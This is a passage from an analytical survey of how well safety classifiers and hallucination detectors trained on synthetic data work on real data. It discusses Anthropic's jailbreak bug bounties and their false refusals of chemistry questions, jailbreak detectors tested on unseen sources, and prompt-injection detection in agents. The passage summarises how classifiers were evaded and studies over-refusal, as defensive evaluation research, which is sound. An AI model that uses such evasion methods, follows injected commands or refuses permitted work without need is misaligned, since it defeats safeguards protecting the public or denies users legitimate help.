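- Some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

After people labelled the batch, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the texts chosen this way. About 40% of the chosen texts were labelled as unwanted in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

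The random part guards against the weakness of IBM's selection for Granite Guardian, which left out harmful replies that the model confidently classed as harmless. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a personal blog post, summarises a Google method that also focuses human labelling on difficult cases. A language model first labels a large pool, and experts then label only examples from regions where the model's positive and negative labels overlap.

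### Setting the threshold on real conversations

A classifier can rank texts well and still flag far too many of them if its developers choose the threshold on the wrong data. Suppose the company with the mystery game wants to flag at most 2% of harmless questions. It has 1,000 synthetic harmless questions, and the table uses invented scores to compare them with 1,000 real harmless questions and 100 real attempts to learn the culprit.

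| Score | Synthetic harmless | Real harmless | Attempts to learn the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 900 | 700 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 80 | 15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 5 | 45 |

On the synthetic questions, a threshold of 0.4 flags 15 + 4 + 1 = 20, or 2%, and catches 85 of the 100 attempts. On the real questions, the same threshold flags 100, or 10%. Real players might quote suspicious dialogue or ask two things at once, which never happens in the synthetic questions. To keep to its limit, the company has to raise the threshold to 0.6, which catches only 70 attempts. If the synthetic questions are instead harder than the real ones, the company will set the threshold too high and miss attempts that it could have caught.

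For Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues used real conversations to limit false positives. They tried different combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the chatbot without classifiers.
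- On single-turn WildChat queries, the whole system could wrongly refuse at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

Two of the limits apply to the increase in refusals, because the chatbot already refuses some harmless requests on its own. The team had to set the two classifiers' thresholds together, since either classifier can block a conversation and their false alarms add up unless both flag the same texts.

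When a policy is narrow, few real conversations violate it. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about chemical weapons, for example, so developers can treat nearly all ordinary traffic as acceptable without labelling it. This doesn't work for hallucination detectors, because a large share of a chatbot's answers may contain errors. Their developers need human-labelled answers to set the threshold for flagging an error, and the choice of threshold can greatly affect results. In MiniCheck's results, tuning it removed more than half of the apparent gain from synthetic data.

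### Keeping real data for the final test

Data used to choose the threshold makes the finished system look better than it is, so developers need separate real data for the final test. Sharma's team used 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Treated as a simple proportion, that increase has a margin of error of about 0.17 points. With 200 conversations, a single refusal would have changed the result by 0.5 points.

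A synthetic test set can give a very different estimate of a classifier's error rate than a human-written one. In *NodeSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating test questions, one safety classifier passed 13.69% of human-written queries about self-harm as safe, and 56.35% of the generated ones. The generated queries were designed to have a more complex structure, so the higher figure is a better measure of how the classifier handles difficult cases than of how often it would fail with ordinary users.

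If the training and test data both include synthetic examples, the test can overstate how well a classifier performs on real ones. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) describes classifiers trained with increasing shares of generated fake news. On a test set that mixed real and generated articles, F1 rose from 0.529 with no synthetic data to 0.695 with a 90% share. On real fake news alone, performance fell sharply as the share grew, and only a 10% share did not reduce it.

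## From generated hallucinations to natural ones

Developers usually test a detector trained on injected errors on more errors from the same generator. In use, it has to find natural hallucinations, which are errors that a model or a person made without being asked to. Detectors trained on injected errors find natural ones too, but sometimes raise many false alarms. In the most detailed test, on scientific peer reviews, a detector found all 20 genuine errors but raised about 13 false alarms for every genuine error.

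### How the two kinds of error differ

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, sorts errors by origin. Natural errors occur when a model does an ordinary task, and synthetic errors come from a procedure for creating them. Semi-natural errors occur when developers make a mistake more likely, for instance by withholding the document that a question is about, but don't write the mistake themselves.

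Injected errors may differ in type from those chatbots make. For the Harbour Museum passage, a rule might change the year of the storm, while a chatbot might add a captain whom the passage never mentions. Injected errors may also be in the wrong places. Most injection methods change one phrase in a correct answer, but a chatbot that confuses the Marion with another lifeboat may get the next three sentences wrong as well. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation of HAD that it handles one error per answer, whereas real answers often contain several. An edited phrase can also be worded differently from the text around it. Developers decide how often injected errors occur, typically in about half of the examples, while natural ones may occur in 2% of texts or in 50%.

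Natural errors also depend on which model made them. *OptArgus* (2026) concerns language models that turn a description of a planning problem into equations and code. Its natural test set contains the output of 13 models on 484 problems each. The set excludes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few mistakes on these problems for a large annotation study. A natural test set may therefore consist mostly of weaker models' mistakes, which will seldom appear in the output that a detector for the newest models checks.

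A strong criticism of injected errors comes from machine translation. According to *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), Guerreiro, Voita and Martins argued in 2023 that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from the hallucinations of real translation systems. Real systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence with little or no connection to the original, or repeat a phrase over and over, an error that swapping a name in a good translation can't produce.

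### Learning to recognise the edit

A detector may rely on signs of editing instead of checking the source. MiniCheck's paired documents guard against this shortcut. The shortcut may work as well as checking the source on test data from the same pipeline, but the detector may miss natural errors because they contain no edits. It may also flag correct answers that are oddly worded.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke measured how well a detector can do using only such clues. They corrupted English translations of Sinhala sentences in five ways, including swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites, and left the Sinhala unchanged. They then trained one detector on the Sinhala and English together and another on the English alone.

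| Detector | AUC on generated errors |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the Sinhala source | 0.970 |
| The same detector, tested with the wrong source | 0.540 |
| The same detector, tested with no source | 0.507 |
| Trained and tested on the English alone | 0.850 |

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke take the drop to about 0.5 as evidence that their detector relies on the source. It does use the source, but this experiment can't show that it ignores the style of the edits. Given the wrong source, it flagged every sentence, which is the right answer because none of them is a translation of that source. The last row is more informative, because a detector that has never seen a word of Sinhala gets about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the full detector's score. The researchers acknowledge that their data contains such stylistic clues.

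The detector has not been tested on human-labelled natural errors. When it was run on 1,485 sentences from each of eight translation systems, it flagged 3% of one system's output and 29% of another's. The second system may well be worse, but nobody has checked how many of the flags are correct. Some are probably false alarms caused by the training labels, which can mark "said" as a hallucination where the reference translation has "stated".

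A test can be unrealistic even when its hallucinations match the style of the correct answers. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, had GPT-4o rewrite its own medical answers as hallucinations while preserving their structure and style. Two versions of their classifier labelled 97.7% and 98.4% of the texts correctly. But when GPT-4o was asked five times whether each text contained a hallucination, its majority answer was right 96.2% of the time. GPT-4o could easily detect the errors it had written, so the scores are little evidence of how well the classifier would catch mistakes that GPT-4o makes but does not detect.

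Developers can check whether a detector relies on shortcuts by training a second one without the source, as in the Sinhala study. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing a detector with naive classifiers that use simple features of the training set, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it. If a classifier that uses only answer length scores nearly as well, for example, the detector may have learned little else.

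### A bound on errors in new data

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), limits how much worse a classifier can do on a new kind of data. Let S be the generated examples and T the natural ones, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a detector h on each. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

In words, the error rate on natural examples is at most the error rate on generated ones, plus a measure of how much the two kinds of data differ, plus λ. The last term is the lowest total of the two error rates that any single detector of the same class could achieve:

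λ = min [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)], taken over all detectors h′ in the class.

The middle term depends on how often two detectors disagree:

½ d(S, T) = max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|, taken over all pairs of detectors h₁ and h₂ in the class.

Suppose one detector checks answers against the source and another looks for signs of editing. They disagree on 2% of generated answers, because both are nearly always right, but on 32% of natural answers. If no other pair of detectors has a larger gap between these two rates, ½ d(S, T) is 0.30. If each detector has an error rate of 5% on generated answers and λ is 0.04, either could have an error rate of up to 39% on natural ones. The detector that checks the source might be wrong on only 6% of natural answers, but the bound is the same for both because the generated data can't be used to tell which one relies on a shortcut.

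The term λ covers conflicts over labels. If "said" is labeled a hallucination in the training data but human annotators accept it, no detector can agree with both, however similar the texts are. OpenAI used a critic to reduce the distance between public examples and real traffic by making them harder to tell apart, but this could not have resolved a conflict over labels.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error rate, so a large distance doesn't mean that a detector will fail. The limit may also be useless for large language models, which can represent so many different rules that some pair could agree on all the generated texts and disagree on all the natural ones. The middle term would then be 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also concerns the overall error rate, which can be low when hallucinations are rare even if the detector misses most of them.

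### Injected errors in peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find statements in peer reviews that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. They trained the detectors on injected errors and tested them on errors people had made. Their data comes from about 38,000 human-written reviews of 12,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences.

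The pipeline began with nine broad types of error, such as wrong numbers and exaggeration, which language models divided into 205 specific ones. For each review sentence, Qwen3-32B picked the types that would fit and rewrote the sentence to contain one. The same model then compared the new sentence with the original, and the pipeline discarded rewrites that meant the same thing. This step confirms that the meaning changed, but it doesn't confirm that the new sentence is false, because it never compares the sentence with the paper.

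Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the resulting data. On reviews from NeurIPS 2024, its F1 for detecting whether a review contained an injected error rose from 0.62 with prompting alone to 0.90 after training. HHEM, the small Vectara detector that did well on complete RAGTruth answers, scored 0.53.

To check whether the detector had merely learned Qwen's style, the team used Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B to inject the errors in new test sets. F1 fell by at most 0.02 with Mistral and rose slightly with Llama. This is good evidence against a shortcut specific to Qwen, but much weaker evidence against shortcuts in general, because all three generators followed the same instructions and list of errors. In every version, a language model had also rewritten the hallucinated sentences, while people had written the acceptable ones, so a detector that simply recognised machine-edited sentences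 would have passed too. Adding harmless rewrites to the acceptable examples would remove that clue. The pipeline already produces some but discards them.

### Twenty genuine errors in 1,161 reviews

For the test on natural errors, two experts checked 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations. The trained detectors had learned only from errors injected into ICLR reviews. The other models worked from a prompt.

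| Model | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The trained Qwen3-32B has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 22.1% (252 / 1,141). Of the 272 reviews it flags, 20 (7.4%) contain an error. It misclassifies 21.7% of all reviews, while a detector that flags nothing would misclassify 1.7% but miss every error.

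Twenty errors are too few to establish a recall of 100%. A detector that misses about one natural error in six would still find all 20 about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to about 83%. GPT-OSS-120B, which was not trained on injected errors, also found all 20, so the perfect score can't be credited to the synthetic data.

Comparing the same model before and after training is a better way to measure the effect of the synthetic data. The table does this for Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors from ICLR, with NeurIPS reviews used in both tests. The false-positive rates for the generated errors are derived from the published precision and recall.

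| | Recall, injected errors | False positives, injected-error test | Recall, natural errors | False positives, natural-error test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 36% | 95% | 30% |
| After training | 85% | 13% | 100% | 22% |

Training removed nearly two-thirds of the false alarms in the test with injected errors, but only a quarter of those in the natural test. One likely reason is that the acceptable reviews in the synthetic dataset are unusually clean. The pipeline keeps only reviews that agree with the conference's summary of the reviewers' opinions, while the natural test includes reviews of every quality. Recall is harder to compare between the two tests, because the untrained model already found 19 of the 20 natural errors.

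The experts may have overlooked some subtle errors, in which case the true recall is lower and some of the apparent false alarms are correct. A second check still suggests that precision is low. The team ran a trained detector on 13,803 reviews and had experts examine 200 consecutive flags, of which they confirmed 11 (5.5%). Some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper they were reviewing.

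The confirmed errors are mostly small slips. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Another misquoted "maximax" as "minimax" and then accused the paper of contradicting itself. Lin and colleagues note that these errors fit their list of types. This is expected, because the detector that selected them was trained to find those types. Any errors of other types would more likely be in the reviews it did not flag.

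Lin and colleagues propose using the detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. That would reduce the number of reviews to read from 1,161 to 272. If Claude Opus 4.7 were the second stage and gave the same verdicts as before, the combination would find 17 errors, as many as Claude finds alone, and save about three-quarters of the cost of running Claude. A person could find all 20 errors among the 272 reviews, but would also have to check the 252 sound ones.

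This result is compatible with the criticism from machine translation. A person who misremembers a name or a number makes much the same change as a program that swaps one, so such errors are easy to imitate. When a translation system gets stuck in a loop, the error doesn't resemble an edit. Chatbot errors probably fall between the two. Among detectors trained largely on generated examples, MiniCheck did well on natural model output, while HAD barely beat guessing on FaithBench.

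### Evidence from images and medicine

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on image restoration, in which a model sharpens a poor image and may invent structures that aren't there. They injected false structures into restored brain scans and trained a small detector to find them, given the restored image and the poor original. Its AUC was 0.91 for false structures that conflicted with the original scan and 0.77 for those consistent with it. On 300 real outputs from three restoration models, the AUC was 0.73.

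The score on real outputs is thus close to the score on the harder injected errors and well below the score on the easier ones, so an average of the two would have overestimated performance on real outputs. Unreliable labels may account for part of the drop. Two experts who marked the hallucinated regions in 50 images reached a kappa of only 0.30.

Training on natural errors and testing on injected ones also gives uneven results. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained small classifiers on RAGTruth's natural errors and tested them on HaluEval's injected ones, using four language models. The classifiers read a language model's internal state while it processes an answer it did not write.

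| HaluEval task | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarisation | 0.643–0.704 |

For three of the four models, the classifiers did better on HaluEval's injected question-answering errors than on natural ones from RAGTruth, which suggests that HaluEval's wrong answers are easier to spot. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which probably explains the weaker scores on HaluEval's dialogue. RAGTruth does contain summaries, but the AUC on HaluEval's summaries was still 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's own. Matching the task is therefore not enough to make a detector work on errors of a different origin, whether it was trained on injected errors or natural ones.

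A classifier trained on errors that a model really made can also learn shortcuts. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained another classifier on answers that Llama 3.3 gave to questions about clinical trials, with labels from a language model. To get clear examples of both classes, they used answers written from a full summary of the trial and answers written from its title alone. Of the full-summary answers, 97% were factual and 0.3% hallucinated, compared with 38% and 31% of the title-only answers. With 1,500 answers in each group, about 465 of the 470 hallucinations would come from the title-only group, but only 28% of the factual answers would. A classifier that could tell which group an answer came from, perhaps because answers based on a title are vaguer, would reach an AUC of about 0.85 without checking any facts.

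The actual classifier scored 0.95. It also scored 0.96 on a separate set of accurate and falsified texts about diseases, where that clue would not have helped, so it had probably learned something more general. However, the falsified texts may have contained other clues.

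## From generated jailbreaks to real attackers and users

Anthropic has offered rewards for breaking its classifiers, and very few people found a method that worked on every question. The classifiers now refuse very few ordinary requests, but the first generation refused far more from people who asked about chemistry. Other researchers found that classifiers can miss most attacks from sources not in their training data.

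### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers trained from the same model. The team invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. Each received ten forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of them. The top reward was $15,000. The team focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon.

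An answer counted if a language model judged that it had at least half as much detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. The attackers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

The team estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The attackers had advantages that real ones would lack, since they knew how the system was built and, for most of the program, could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. But answers with half the detail were enough to earn payment, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

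One report seemed to answer everything because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, so better training data would not have helped.

The prototype's main fault was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A classifier that blocks everything is impossible to beat, so the bounty says little about whether generated data can teach a classifier where to draw the line. The team later retrained the classifiers for the same subjects with a better method, which brought false positives down to about 1.74% of traffic. It also replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against several systems:

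| System | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | 14% |
| With the prototype's input classifier added | 2% |
| With both of the prototype's classifiers added | 0.5% |

The improved classifiers let through even fewer prompts than the prototype did, but the attackers had written these prompts for the prototype and had no chance to adapt them. The first figure is low because the attackers often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers, and then even a model without safeguards gave no useful answer.

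### What a partial success is worth

Sharma's team also estimated how much these partial answers would help someone carry out a long technical process. In their model, the person has to complete every step in turn. The chance of completing a step is 0.95 with full detail from Claude and 0.50 with half the detail. Based on the most successful attacker, who got full detail on six of the ten questions, the team assumed full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance per step is then

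0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

For a process with 50 steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of success by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000.

The team's own simulation gives a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000. Both figures assume that a person gets only one try at each step. If people can notice a failure and try once more with the same chance of success, the chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.05² ≈ 0.998 without classifiers and 1 − 0.23² ≈ 0.947 with them, and the reduction shrinks to a factor of about 13. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can recover from some errors, and present the model only as an illustration.

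### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers screened for chemical weapons content. Participants faced eight questions, arranged as levels. Anthropic updated its announcement after the event to report 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for several questions. The four received $55,000 in total.

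The chemical-weapons classifiers had looked stronger against generated attacks. In the automated test, no single transformation worked on all ten questions, and Sharma's team took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. It took people a week to find a universal jailbreak for what was probably a similar system.

The prototype in the bug bounty withstood more hours of attack, but this is weak evidence that it was stronger. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, once every 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is then

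e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 28%.

The demonstration also differed from real use. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have retrained them after the first successful attack, as Sangfor does with its classifier.

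### Refusals for ordinary users and for chemists

The chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 points, which Anthropic's announcement describes as not statistically significant. Since classifiers can only add refusals, the uncertainty is about the size of the increase.

The average increase in refusals across all users also understates the effect on the few who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them without any classifiers, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals for general traffic.

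The table below adds the false-positive rates on exam questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. Its last column shows the chance that someone making 20 such requests would be blocked at least once, if blocks were independent.

| Kind of request | Blocked by the classifiers | At least one block in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations on any subject | 0.38% | 7% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% | 26% |
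| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% | 50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% | 99.8% |

Blocks are probably distributed unevenly, with chemists who work close to a restricted subject seeing them constantly and most other chemists seeing few. The gap between WildChat and GPQA suggests that most users' questions are easier than the exam's. But on a service for research chemists, the block rate should be closer to GPQA's than to the average for Claude.ai.

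### Reading the question and answer together

The first generation's main weakness was that each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. Attackers could get past the classifiers by disguising the conversation, but this also made the chatbot less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the chatbot's capability less.

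They built three successors to the old design, all of which read the question and answer together, and ran a bug bounty on each system. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Guarded model | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
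|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham's team credits the second row's improvement over the first to the change in what the classifier reads. New training data can't explain it, because both systems learned from the same kind of synthetic data, and the exchange classifier is the standard input classifier applied to the whole conversation, with no special training. The team also set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

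However, the new system also checked answers with a larger model than the old one did, a classifier trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma's team had already found that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so some of the gain may come from the classifier's size.

The guarded model also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how well a system resists attack. Results from the replayed bounty prompts support this view, since ordinary safety training lowered the success rate by only two points, while the classifiers lowered it by more than 13. A more capable model might also follow complicated attack instructions better, so the comparison may understate the exchange classifier's benefit.

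The small counts are a larger problem. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The evidence is even weaker for attacks that answered all eight questions at half the detail, with four against the old system (0.0058 per 1,000 queries) and one against the exchange classifier (0.0044 per 1,000).

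Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, and chance alone would produce so few only about 4% of the time. But for the last two systems, the team replaced half of the questions, raised the rewards and gave attackers more information, so the pooled comparison reflects several changes at once. A cleaner test would compare two classifiers of the same size guarding the same model, one reading only the answer and the other reading both the question and the answer.

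### The final system

In the final system, the linear probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. Their scores on recorded attacks agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers did.

The bounty hunters found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of attacks. This is the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but at the two-stage design's rate, they would still have found at most one vulnerability in the same number of queries about 48% of the time. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours, they would have had about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

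Tests of the two-stage design also show how much a bounty program can miss. No participant found an attack that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

It is also unclear whether the newer classifiers were trained only on generated attacks. To compare probes and classifiers, Cunningham's team used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work had never been used in training. That wording implies that other attackers' work had been used. If so, training on real attacks may account for part of the classifiers' resistance to human attackers.

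To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would flag without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries" but defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some flagged queries may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so the false-positive rate could be slightly lower.

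Anthropic also describes the figure as an 87% drop from the original system, whose rate was 0.38%. The two rates come from different classifiers, thresholds and traffic. When Cunningham's team rebuilt the old design with its own thresholds, the rate was 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a drop of about 32%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less often than the final one. The final system's main advantage is that it uses 3.5% of the computing power that the old classifiers needed.

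According to the paper, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, so chemists may not have benefited from the lower average false-positive rate. The paper doesn't report false positives on chemistry questions for any of these systems.

### Attacks from unseen sources

Human testing is expensive, so most researchers instead test on whole datasets left out of training. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combined nine public datasets, some written by people and some generated. They first split the combined data at random, so every dataset appeared in both the training and test data. Then they trained on four datasets and tested on the other five.

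LightGBM in the table is a set of decision trees that mostly uses word and letter frequencies, and the others are language models. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, unseen sources | Attacks caught, unseen sources | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26.0% | about 3 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 47.9% | about 19 |
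| Gemma 2 2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 66.5% | about 22 |
| Mamba 130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 97.5% | about 41 |

All four classifiers score within 0.014 of one another on the random split, so these differences don't show up there. LightGBM also missed attacks with high confidence. With a simple text filter in front of it, it classified 72% of the unseen attacks as clearly harmless. A two-stage system that forwards only doubtful cases would not send those attacks to its stronger classifier.

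Mamba's results may simply reflect training on the same sources used to test it. Majhi and colleagues conclude that it recognises an attacker's intent rather than particular words, but they appear to have used one Mamba model for every test, and its training data seems to have included the mixture of all nine sources. Training Gemma on that mixture raised its F1 on the five supposedly unseen sources from 0.795 to 0.997. Mamba also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts, so it did not separate attacks from harmless prompts well.

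F1 is a poor measure here because 97% of the test prompts are attacks. A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985. Meta's PromptGuard flagged all 100 harmless prompts and still scored 0.984.

Changing the data source may also have changed the task. The five held-out collections consist mainly of openly harmful requests, while much of the training data consists of requests wrapped in jailbreak techniques. In Piet and colleagues' terms, the classifiers were trained to recognise exploits and then tested on bare payloads. The low scores are good evidence that a classifier trained on one collection may not work well on another, but they don't isolate the effect of generated data.

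The study also reports the false-positive rate of Granite Guardian's jailbreak detection, which IBM's paper does not include. On the random split, the two-billion-parameter version 3.0 caught 95.2% of the attacks but flagged 64.5% of the harmless prompts. Some of these false positives may reflect a different definition of a jailbreak. Much of the harmless text probably comes from prompt collections shared online, where role play is common, and Granite Guardian can flag role play as a jailbreak even when the content is harmless.

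### Prompt injection in agents

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker, a detector for commands hidden in the emails, web pages and records that an AI agent reads. It measures how a language model divides its attention between the user's instruction and the data it has fetched:

focus score = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data).

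Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email. If the model gives 0.3 of its attention to the request and 0.2 to the email, the focus score is 0.6. A command injected into the email might shift those shares to 0.1 and 0.3, lowering the score to 0.25. A language model has hundreds of components, called attention heads, that each divide attention differently. Attention Tracker uses examples generated by GPT-4 to select the heads whose focus scores fall most under attack, and reports that this selection worked on other data without retraining.

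Kawasaki and Lee checked this claim with five language models. They also tried their own variant, which uses all the heads and gives each a weight. The table shows average AUC.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, GPT-4 data | Variant, GPT-4 data | Variant, trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, short prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject, emails from an attack competition | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
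| InjecAgent, results from software tools | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo, tasks in banking and Slack | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the detector fitted on GPT-4 data was barely better than guessing. AgentDojo's records are much longer than the prompts in deepset, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked records largely overlap. In one of the language models, about 42% of the attention heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention during an attack, the opposite of the pattern Attention Tracker relies on.

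The generated data was only part of the problem. Attention Tracker did no better on AgentDojo when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on the other three benchmarks, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.62. Its AUC was only 0.62 even when they trained it on AgentDojo itself. The variant reached 0.94 because it could also use the attention heads that moved in the unexpected direction and had examples from the same kind of agent.

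The AgentDojo figures are imprecise because they rest on only 51 samples, some of which went into training. The detector also takes attention as input rather than text, and classifiers that use text may fail in different cases. It did fairly well on LLMail-Inject, whose attacks came from people competing to defeat an email assistant. But they were adapting to other defences, and a language model wrote the harmless emails in the test, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the attacks. In these experiments, moving from short prompts to an agent's long records reduced the detector's performance more than moving from generated attacks to human ones did.
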